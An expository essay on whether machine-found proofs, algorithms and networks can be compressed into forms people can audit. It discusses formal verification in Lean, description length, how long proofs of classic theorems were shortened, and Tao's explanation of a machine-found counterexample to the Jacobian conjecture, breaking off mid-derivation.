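# Can solutions found by machine search be compressed into forms people can audit?

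## What is being compressed, and what an auditor needs

Machine search is any automatic process that tries many candidates and keeps those that pass a test. It produces mathematical proofs, algorithms and trained neural networks, and much of its output is correct but too long or too tangled for a person to follow. For example, the AI company Anthropic has announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take about five months.

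Researchers who work on compression study whether solutions found by machine search have shorter forms that a person can audit. Auditing a solution here means checking what it does and why it works, well enough to find errors and predict its behaviour on new cases.

### Three kinds of found object

A formal proof is a list of statements in a fixed symbolic language. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which each entry is either an axiom of logic or a statement B preceded by both A and "A implies B". Checking a step requires no judgement, so a computer can check them all. Most of the machine-made proofs in recent news use Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks the proofs.

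An explicit construction is an object whose existence settles a question. Leonhard Euler guessed that a fifth power is never the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer search, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can check with a calculator. An algorithm is also a construction, but test runs cannot show that it works on every input, so it usually needs an accompanying proof.

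A trained network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Nesterov's examples are networks that beat grandmasters at chess or tell cats from dogs. They turn a position or a picture into numbers, multiply those by one matrix after another and return an answer. Nobody can look at the matrices and explain which chess insight wins the game.

Training is a form of search, although nobody lists the candidates and crosses them off. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights. A training program runs the network on examples, sums up its errors in a single number called the loss, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each setting of the weights is a candidate program,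 and the loss is the test. Because the slope of the loss guides each change, the method doesn't have to try candidates blindly and can search a space far too large to enumerate.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a January 2026 essay, explains an older picture of learning as search, in which Ray Solomonoff's ideal learner considers all possible programs and prefers short ones. An ordinary loss function doesn't reward readability, and neither does a proof checker, which accepts a clumsy proof as readily as an elegant one.

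### What an auditor may want to know

People who ask for an "understandable" solution can mean quite different things. An auditor may want to know:

- that the result is correct;
- that the statement the computer checked is the one people intended;
- why the result holds;
- what will happen on new cases.

A certificate, meaning a record that a simple program can check to confirm a result, establishes only that the result is correct, and how firmly depends on the checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. In everyday use, a double blue tick appears beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if an earlier result that the proof relies on has a gap. The user has to print the list of axioms to expose the gap. The strictest check compares the submission with a statement that someone wrote in a trusted file, builds the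 proof in an isolated environment and runs it through several independently written kernels. Lean's developers recommend this for AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. It still assumes that the kernels do not all share a bug, and bugs do occur. Trail of Bits used one, since patched, to get the blue ticks for a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Still, a computer reads the proof, so a person's work hardly grows with its length.

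Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement", according to the Lean Language Reference. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce proofs, warns that anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, even though the formula means something else.

Honest mistakes in translating a claim into a formal statement are subtler. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translator who forgets to add "nonempty" makes the statement false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain a maximum. This mistake does limited harm, because the false statement can't be proved. If the formal statement is instead easier than the intended one, proving it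 produces a valid certificate for the wrong claim. Something close to this happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved number 124 in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. In a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened under the title *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct. But Erdős had asked the question in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from the original paper, appeared to remain unsolved.

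Such errors can remain even after careful work. Over ten months, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand and reviewed every translation. They then used AI models to look for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more cases, the published papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorems are false. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, sort such errors by origin: the translator misread a clear statement, the original left something unspoken, or the original was itself wrong. Of the 291 errors that contributors to their collection had fixed, at least 83 percent were the translator's own.

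An audit of 100 of the collection's statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were harmless variants at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable as written, and three weakened the claim and could have let a false success through. That last share is small, but still too large for anyone who plans to rely on one particular theorem. Firsching and colleagues have a person inspect the statement whenever they receive a proof of an open conjecture. The inspector has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof, so shortening the proof doesn't make this part of the audit easier.

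It matters a lot for the other two aims. The sum of fifth powers above is correct and its meaning is clear, but nobody learns from it why four fifth powers can add up to a fifth power, or whether five sixth powers might add up to a sixth power. A theorem already covers every case within its scope, so the "new cases" are neighbouring problems to which the method might extend. For a network, they are inputs that nobody has tried. The closest thing most networks have to a certificate is a good score on a test set, which is evidence about inputs like those in the test.

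### Measuring length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. The second records fair coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. The third looks random but has four times as many 0s as 1s, and a code that exploits the imbalance shortens it to roughly 7,200 bits.

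The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a constant that is the same for every string. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can determine which of two descriptions is shorter. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so practical methods use a more restricted language in which the shortest description is computable, and they miss some regularities as a result.

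The best-known practical version is Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle. In its simplest form it recommends the model that minimizes

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L stands for length in bits. Suppose someone wants to describe a scatter of points with a curve. A straight line takes few bits to specify but misses many points, and each miss costs bits to correct. A curve with as many coefficients as there are points passes through every one, but its coefficients take as much space as the data did. The minimum usually lies at a fairly simple curve with small errors. If the model assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(data given model), so data that the model makes likely are cheap to write down. Grünwald ties this to prediction: a regularity that shortens the record of past data is also the thing to bet on for future data.

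The first term is awkward to measure for a neural network. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, weights are continuous, so anyone who wants to count their bits must first round them, and the network's description length depends on the precision chosen.

Both terms of the formula appear in a small example. To add modulo 113 is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The complete addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. At seven bits an entry it takes 89,383 bits. One line of Python replaces it:

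`def f(a, b): return (a + b) % 113`

That line is 33 characters, or 264 bits, about 340 times shorter than the table. The compression is lossless because the line reproduces every entry, which a computer can confirm instantly. It also helps with aims that a certificate doesn't meet, since a reader can see where each entry comes from and guess how to change the line for 127. A small network that learned this table has become a standard test case for people who recover algorithms from weights.

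Now suppose a search had produced a table that departs from addition in 20 places. The line plus a list of exceptions is still lossless. Each exception needs 14 bits for its position and seven for its value, so the list adds 420 bits, for a total of 684. Dropping the list makes the compression lossy. Fidelity, which is how closely a simplified version reproduces the original on stated inputs, is then 99.8 percent. Despite this high fidelity, an auditor who relied on the simplified version to find where the table goes wrong would miss all 20 places.

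The stated inputs matter as much as the percentage. If we shorten the line for the correct table further, to `a + b`, it matches 6,441 of the 12,769 entries, or 50.4 percent. But an auditor who tested only numbers up to 56 would see it match every time. Fidelity also differs from accuracy because it measures agreement with the original solution, including its mistakes, so a faithful copy of a flawed network has the same flaws.

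### Why the shortest version may not be the clearest

The line of Python is short partly because the percent sign stands for a division procedure that is built into the language and that most readers learned at school. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) applies the same idea to machine-made mathematics. He proposes measuring a proof by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof can then use a concept from the library without spelling it out, so the concept adds almost nothing to the proof's length. A passage that recurs within a proof can also be given a name and written out only once. Letovsky thinks elegance and abstraction often amount to such savings, but he allows that size may not be the only criterion.

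Readers who haven't already learned the concept must learn it before they can follow an argument that uses it. Browning and colleagues mention theorems about finite groups whose statements are elementary but whose proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose own proof fills more than ten thousand pages. A proof can cite the classification in one line. That line may be the clearest argument available to a specialist, but it refers anyone else to a large body of journal articles.

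A neural network can have a short, lossless description that doesn't help anyone understand it. In principle, anyone with the training program, the data and the random starting point can rebuild the network exactly. For a network trained on the addition table, this recipe is very short because the data fit in one line of code, but following it only reproduces the same unexplained matrices.

Research on how programmers read code suggests what is missing. For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) filmed six professional programmers who talked aloud while changing a Fortran program of about 300 lines that kept personnel records. Their task was to add a way to restore a deleted record. Letovsky and Soloway argue that understanding a program means recovering its goals and the plans, or standard techniques, that carry them out. They found that readers go wrong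 when the lines of one plan are far apart. One programmer saw a line that added 1 to a counter of database changes, decided that restoring a record was also a change, and copied the line. But the program used the counter only to decide whether to save the file at the end of a session, and a restoration undoes a change, so the counter should have gone down. The programmer wasn't looking at the routine that explained this, and so made a wrong prediction about a new case even though every line was legible.

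Another line, `IREC = 0`, came just after the deletion of a record and puzzled several of the six. It was there to stop a distant search routine from reusing its pointer to the deleted record. Letovsky and Soloway remark that a proof of correctness written alongside the code would contain the assertion that the variable is now 0 at this line, which would not help the reader understand why the line is there. The program also contained a redundancy that none of its readers noticed. Removing it would save three lines and two variables, though Letovsky and Soloway concede that one could defend the longer version as easier to read.

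The study is small, with six people and 300 lines, as its authors acknowledge, but later work is consistent with its findings. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) surveys six theories of how programmers understand code. In Letovsky's theory, the reader builds a layer of goals, a layer of data structures and functions, and links that show which part serves which goal. A part whose link is missing has a "dangling purpose". Much of reading code consists of trying to fill such gaps, and Letovsky's *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) describes professionals asking questions and making conjectures about the code they were reading. The survey also cites experiments in which experts did significantly better on code that followed familiar plans than on code that did not.

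Nothing in particular steers machine search toward familiar plans, and the solutions it finds often have no layer of goals. There may not even be an intention to recover, since gradient descent does not set weights for reasons that anyone could look up. A reader can still work out what each part contributes by tracing what depends on it and seeing what fails when it is removed.

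## How mathematicians turned long first proofs into teachable ones

Mathematicians were shortening difficult proofs long before computers wrote any. They have mostly used five operations: defining a concept that captures a recurring pattern, proving a lemma (an intermediate result) once and reusing it, finding a more general statement that is easier to prove, using symmetry to cover several cases with one, and changing the method. These operations had very different results in the proofs of four well-known theorems.

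### The prime number theorem

In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which is that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, tends to 1 as x grows. Both used the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and its extension to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. According to Zagier's *Newman's Short Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, they first showed that ζ has no zeros on the line where the real part of s is 1, and then deduced the theorem from that. Hadamard's paper was about 20 pages long, and de la Vallée Poussin needed about 25 pages for the first step alone, according to Art of Problem Solving's *Prime Number Theorem*.

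The argument about zeros soon shrank to a few lines, which rest on the identity

3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)² ≥ 0.

It follows that ζ(σ)³ · |ζ(σ + it)|⁴ · |ζ(σ + 2it)| is at least 1 for every σ greater than 1. Suppose ζ had a zero at 1 + it. As σ falls towards 1, the cube grows like 1/(σ − 1)³, but the fourth power shrinks at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴, and the remaining factor stays bounded. The product would then tend to 0, which is impossible because it is always at least 1.

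The deduction of the theorem took much longer to simplify. Mathematicians whittled it down for decades, as nLab's *proof of the prime number theorem* recounts, until Donald Newman found a short version in 1980. Its core is a lemma about a bounded function f(t) and the integral

g(z) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) e^(−zt) dt,

which makes sense at first only when z has a positive real part. If g extends analytically to the line where the real part is 0, then ∫₀^∞ f(t) dt converges. To apply the lemma, let θ(x) be the sum of log p over all primes p up to x, and take f(t) = θ(eᵗ)e⁻ᵗ − 1. An older estimate by Pafnuty Chebyshev shows that f is bounded, and the absence of zeros supplies the extension. The lemma then shows that the integral of (θ(x) − x)/x² from 1 to infinity converges. Because θ never decreases, that could not happen if θ(x) kept straying from x by some fixed percentage. So θ(x)/x tends to 1, which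 is the prime number theorem in another form.

Newman integrated along finite paths in the complex plane, where earlier proofs had used infinite ones. Zagier's account fills four journal pages and uses hardly anything beyond Cauchy's theorem, which is taught in a first course in complex analysis, as the Mathematical Association of America noted when it gave the article a prize. *A Simple Proof of the Wiener-Ikehara Tauberian Theorem* modifies Newman's technique to prove a more general result whose earlier proofs were quite involved.

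This proof shrank greatly over 84 years. Zagier's short version relies on what its readers already know, and Fremlin (2026), in *The Prime Number Theorem*, had to expand it to include the parts of complex integration that Zagier takes for granted. The short version also loses a little information, since it omits the estimate that longer arguments give of how fast the ratio approaches 1.

A short proof can still be hard to follow. In 1949 Atle Selberg published a proof of the prime number theorem that avoids complex analysis. His paper is nine pages long, according to the references in Korevaar's *On Newman's quick way to the prime number theorem* (1982), which makes it much shorter than the papers of 1896. But Zagier calls this kind of proof very intricate and much less clearly motivated than the analytic one.

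### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They worked with a graph that has a vertex for each region and an edge for each shared border. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest graph that needs a fifth colour. That graph could not contain a vertex with only three neighbours, because one could remove the vertex, colour the smaller graph with four colours, and restore the vertex in a colour its neighbours lack. A reducible configuration is a local arrangement that cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. The theorem therefore follows from any unavoidable list of reducible configurations.

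To prove that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use discharging. They first add edges until every face of the graph is a triangle, which can only make colouring harder. They give each vertex a charge equal to 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the total is positive by Euler's formula. They then move charge between nearby vertices by fixed rules that don't change the total, so at least one vertex must end up with a positive charge. Finally, they show that every such vertex has a listed configuration nearby.

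Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem used 487 rules and between 1,476 and 1,482 configurations, depending on the published count. The configurations took over 1,000 hours of computer time, and the part for people to check filled 400 pages of microfiche, according to The Aperiodical's *just how big is a big proof* (2016). In 1993 four mathematicians set out to read the proof and soon gave up. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make up their own proof along the same lines, according to *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996).

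Robertson and colleagues took a year to produce their proof of the four-color theorem, which has 633 configurations and 32 rules. They never had to look more than two steps away from an overcharged vertex, so they avoided the configurations that wrap around and meet themselves, which had caused Appel and Haken much trouble. But the argument that the list is unavoidable still contains about 13,000 lines. A person can check any one of these lines but not really all of them, so Robertson and colleagues wrote them in a form that a computer can check in minutes. They report that they chose most of the 32 rules by trial and error, with "no particular plan or pattern", so the only reason for including any one of those rules is that the whole set works.

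Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used only configurations that can be ruled out by recolouring alone. For over half of the 633 configurations in the earlier proof, a person has to find a smaller arrangement to put in the configuration's place and show that the swap is safe. Without this step, the proof is technically simpler and needs fewer ideas, but it has more cases to check, with 2,822 configurations and 42 rules, and takes more computer time.

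Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, worried about the code. In *Formal Proof*, he points out that running a program many times does not reveal a programmer's mistake, because the program repeats it every time. By 2005 he had turned the whole argument of Robertson and colleagues into a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Steinberger puts the formal proof at 60,000 lines.

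The formal proof is long, but writing it led Gonthier to shorter mathematics. The usual accounts treat a map as a drawing in the plane and rely on facts about curves. Gonthier used an older definition, the hypermap, which is a finite set of points called darts with three functions, e, n and f, that trace the map's edges, corners and regions. Applying f, then n, then e returns every dart to where it started. This condition still holds if e, n and f are replaced by n, f and e respectively, so each theorem about one function yields two more without a new proof. Gonthier (2008) writes in *The Four Colour Theorem* that this symmetrical presentation "greatly simplified the proof".

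For each of the largest configurations, a program has to check about 20 million cases, and a formal proof that listed them all would be enormous. Gonthier instead proved a lemma once, showing that any configuration the program accepts is reducible. Each of the 633 proofs then consists of citing that lemma and running the program.

The latest proof, in Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues' *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), uses a much longer list, with more than 8,200 configurations, because it proves a stronger theorem. Earlier proofs guarantee one place where a graph can be made smaller. The new proof guarantees a number of separate places that grows in proportion to the graph, so a program can simplify many of them at once. This cuts the time to colour a graph with n vertices from roughly n² steps to n log n, and *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in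 Linear Time* (2026) has since reduced it to a multiple of n.

The new proof was meant to be auditable in another way. Its program sorts more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups that it can handle. The proof uses a computer where the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the analysis written out by hand. Readers don't have to look at the configurations, but they are meant to read the description of the algorithm, the pseudocode and the C++ program. This is compression in the sense of description length, since a short program stands for a vast list of cases. But Gonthier's objection still applies, because no formal proof covers the program.

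The proof of the four colour theorem has therefore shrunk only partly in 50 years. Appel and Haken's hand-checked pages became a script that a machine can read, the list of configurations got shorter and then longer again, and every correct proof still depends on a computer. Carsten Thomassen, who helped write the newest proof, told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026) that he would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer.

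### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Each finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. This result is the classification theorem. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its first proof in several hundred articles, most of them published between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

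Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started a second-generation proof. The first volume came out in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, with more to follow. The original proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, and they expected the new one to need about 5,000.

The second-generation proof is shorter mostly because of hindsight. Mathematicians were still discovering sporadic groups while they wrote the first proof, so they had to allow for unknown groups. Because the full list is now known, those writing the second proof can study a smallest counterexample and assume that all the simple groups inside it are on the list. This lets them collect the properties of the known groups in one place and cite them throughout, whereas the original articles often proved similar facts separately. The method is the reusable lemma applied on a very large scale. Even so, reducing the proof to perhaps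 a third or a half of its length has taken more than 30 years, and only specialists can read the result.

### The Erdős discrepancy problem

The first result in the fourth history came from machine search. In the 1930s Paul Erdős considered infinite sequences whose terms are all +1 or −1. For any step size d, one can add up the first n of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on. Erdős asked whether there is a sequence for which these totals always stay between −C and C for some fixed number C, whatever d and n are.

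For C = 1, a short argument shows that every sequence fails within 12 terms. The sum of the first two terms along any step size d is even and can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so it is 0. The same is true of the first four terms, the first six and so on. Terms d and 2d therefore have opposite signs, as do terms 3d and 4d, 5d and 6d, and each later pair. If term 1 is +, then term 2 is −, term 4 is +, term 3 is −, term 6 is +, term 5 is −, term 10 is + and term 9 is −. Term 12 must then be + to cancel term 9 (with d = 3), but − to cancel term 6 (with d = 6), which is a contradiction. If term 1 is −, all the signs flip and the same contradiction follows.

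For C = 2 nobody had such an argument. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa translated the question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a formula true or proves that there is none. The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within the bound and proved that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. The file recording this proof took up 13 gigabytes, more than the text of Wikipedia at the time.

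In September 2015 the mathematician Terence Tao proved that every sequence fails for every C, in a paper of about 30 pages. An online collaboration called Polymath had shown in 2010 that it was enough to study functions satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b), as long as the values could be any complex numbers of size 1 and not just +1 and −1. Tao combined this with new results in number theory about how such functions behave at neighbouring integers. His theorem is more general than the original problem because it covers sequences of unit vectors in any number of dimensions.

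Tao's 30-page proof came 19 months after the 13-gigabyte certificate, but it isn't a compressed version of it. Tao didn't start from the certificate, and nobody has extracted an idea from it. His general theorem doesn't replace the certificate either, because his argument doesn't show that the longest sequence for C = 2 has exactly 1,160 terms. Establishing that number still requires a computer.

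### How much a lemma can save

Logicians have worked out how much difference lemmas can make. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen devised a system of formal proof with a rule called the cut, which lets one conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B that uses A as a lemma. Gentzen showed that the rule is unnecessary in pure logic, because a mechanical procedure called cut elimination converts any proof with cuts into one without them, roughly by copying the lemma's argument wherever the proof uses the lemma.

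Without lemmas, a proof can grow quickly because it must repeat the same steps wherever they are needed. Suppose each domino in a numbered row knocks over the next, and someone wants to prove that if domino 0 falls, so does domino 2³⁰. Without lemmas, the proof must apply the rule 1,073,741,824 times. A much shorter proof starts by showing that any falling domino brings down the one two places further on. Using that lemma twice gives four places, using the new lemma twice gives eight, and the 30th lemma gives all 2³⁰.

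Lemmas about more complicated statements can shorten proofs even more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described sequences of theorems whose proofs with cuts stay fairly short, while their shortest proofs without cuts grow like a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with one more level for each theorem in the sequence. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. No tower of fixed height keeps up with this growth, so none can bound how much the right lemmas shorten a proof.

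However, these theorems were built to show the effect, and an ordinary long proof may contain no comparable saving. Lemmas can be removed from a proof mechanically, but no efficient method is known for finding the lemmas that would shorten a given proof most. The discrepancy certificate does contain millions of lemmas, because a SAT solver records facts it has derived and reuses them. But each fact concerns particular terms and totals, and none is the kind of general statement about sequences that Tao needed.

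### Whether a proof must be surveyable

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He held that a proof is convincing, formalizable in logic, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had gone through the computer's part of this proof. People believed it because they trusted the machine, which Tymoczko compared to trusting the result of an experiment. In his view, either the theorem had no proof in the traditional sense, or mathematics now accepted experimental evidence.

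Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martians who have a brilliant mathematician named Simon. Simon's results always turn out to be right, so the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko granted that people have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but thought that relying on either one in a proof is an appeal to authority.

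Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On his view, a machine that lets people check more doesn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on this kind of experience, for instance when they trusted a long hand calculation. Robertson and colleagues later made a practical version of this point. They admit that they have to take the compiler and hardware on faith, but they think a person is far more likely to make a mistake in the same casework than every computer is to make the same error.

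The replies are persuasive about correctness, and Gonthier's formal proof strengthens them, because people now have to trust a general-purpose checker rather than a program written for one theorem. They do less to answer the complaint that the casework doesn't teach anyone why four colours are enough. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, separates certifying a result from explaining it, and draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who held that a proof's value lies largely in the methods and connections it contains. Newman's lemma, which was later used to prove another theorem, is a good example.

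### Understanding and the five stages

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that the four colour controversy arose because people wanted a proof that a person could understand, even though they had little doubt that the theorem was true or the proof correct. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they didn't want a list of answers. Ng (2026) quotes the essay in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*.

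This can't be a complete explanation, because Robertson and colleagues began their work out of doubt, mainly about the part that people were supposed to check by hand. But discussions of AI now often start from Thurston's broader claim that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that theorems are a means to that end.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, turns it into a sequence of five stages:

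1. In proof generation, someone or something finds a proof.
2. In verification, people or programs establish that it is correct.
3. In exposition, an author explains it clearly.
4. In digestion, other mathematicians accept the result and work it into their own research.
5. In canonicalization, the result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks.

Tao thinks AI has already sped up the first two stages a great deal. Its record on exposition is mixed, because machine-written proofs tend to explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. Tao expects this to improve, but he also sees a danger in too much polish. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually reveal it through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from this where to slow down. Digestion depends on other people, so authors and their tools cannot complete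 it alone. Canonicalization is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it both the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up.

The four histories fit this scheme only loosely. The prime number theorem has passed through every stage. The four colour theorem had two published proofs, the first decades old, when Gonthier completed its formal verification. It still lacks what Thomassen would regard as the right proof. Specialists have used the classification of finite simple groups for decades while colleagues were still repairing and rewriting its proof.

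Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb for publication, that authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result. He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This standard is milder than Tymoczko's, because Appel and Haken could explain unavoidable sets and reducibility well without having gone through every case. The discrepancy certificate would be harder to defend, because a talk could describe how the solver works but not why a sequence of 1,161 terms is impossible.

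### Do the histories carry over to machine results?

Known cases of long first proofs that got shorter are weak evidence that most do, or that machine-made proofs will, mainly because the cases we remember are a biased sample. People remember the prime number theorem because its proof became short enough to teach, and nobody keeps a list of first proofs that never improved. Other proofs have stayed enormous. Tao notes a similar bias in the evidence about AI and mathematics, where companies announce successes and not failures.

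Even these four cases offer limited support. Only the prime number theorem has a first proof that shrank to a few pages, and that proof was already short enough for one expert to read in days. The parts that most resemble machine output have improved much less. The casework for the four colour theorem still needs a computer, and the discrepancy certificate is as opaque as it was in 2014. In both cases, progress came when people found a better framework around the casework or a route that avoided it.

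Another difficulty is getting mathematicians' attention. These theorems are famous, and mathematicians came back to them for decades. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, will no doubt attract the same interest, but most machine results won't. Tao reports that the online catalogue of Erdős's problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for the proof. He expects such proofs to pile up at every later stage too.

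Machine proofs could also shrink faster than the histories suggest. Much of the time in those histories passed before anyone began the work. Robertson and colleagues needed one year, but they started 17 years after Appel and Haken had finished. Human authors also usually remove detours and repetitions before they publish a proof, so the papers of 1896 had already lost theirs. A search that stops at the first proof to pass the checker leaves them in, and removing them may not require a new idea.

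## A worked case: explaining the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a machine search found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was short enough to fit in a social media post. The formula didn't need to be compressed, but nobody could see why it worked, and mathematicians spent the following days finding out.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Close to any point the map is almost linear, and its Jacobian determinant is the factor by which this linear approximation stretches volumes. If the determinant at a point isn't zero, the map is invertible near that point, so different inputs close to it give different outputs. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. A polynomial map that is invertible near every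 point therefore has a constant, nonzero determinant.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, says that every such map has a global inverse that is also a polynomial map. The exponential function eᶻ, which isn't a polynomial, is invertible near every point but has no global inverse, because it takes the same value at z and z + 2πi.

### The map and its apparent miracle

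On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It took 216 characters, according to Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The collision takes a minute to check by hand, and checking the determinant is a tedious but simple calculus exercise, as Cook remarks in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed both facts in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026, entry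 dated 20 July). They also proved that counterexamples exist in every dimension above three, by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

So the result had a certificate almost at once, but no explanation. Terence Tao showed why it needed one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog two days after the announcement. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three components have 360 in total. With so many more conditions than coefficients to choose, one would expect no interesting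 solution.

### Tao's explanation

Tao's account starts from the multiplication of polynomials in two variables, s and t. Let L = as + bt be a linear polynomial and Q = cs² + dst + et² a quadratic one. Their product is the cubic

LQ = ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³.

Multiplication is therefore a polynomial map that turns the five numbers a, b, c, d, e into four.

A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any one of them can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three genuinely different pairs give the same cubic. There is also a trivial ambiguity, since doubling L and halving Q doesn't change the product. To remove it, Tao uses the resultant,

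Res(L, Q) = a²e − abd + b²c,

which is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, meaning a ratio of s to t at which both vanish. Multiplying L by a number λ and dividing Q by λ multiplies the resultant by λ. If the resultant isn't zero, exactly one choice of λ makes it 1, and Tao keeps only the pairs whose resultant is 1.

Among these pairs, multiplication is one-to-one near every point. The root of L differs from both roots of Q, and a small change in the coefficients moves the roots only slightly. So if we know the cubic and roughly where the root of L was, we can tell which of the three roots belongs to L. The resultant then fixes the scale. The map is still three-to-one across the whole set, because a cubic can be split in three ways, which are far apart.

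This is just the behaviour that the conjecture rules out, except that the conjecture is about maps from ordinary space to itself. The pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional set inside five-dimensional space, and this set is not ordinary four-dimensional space in disguise. Tao therefore cuts it down further by allowing only cubics whose coefficients satisfy one linear equation. He chooses the equation that sets the coefficient of s²t to 1. The allowed inputs are now the solutions of

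a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

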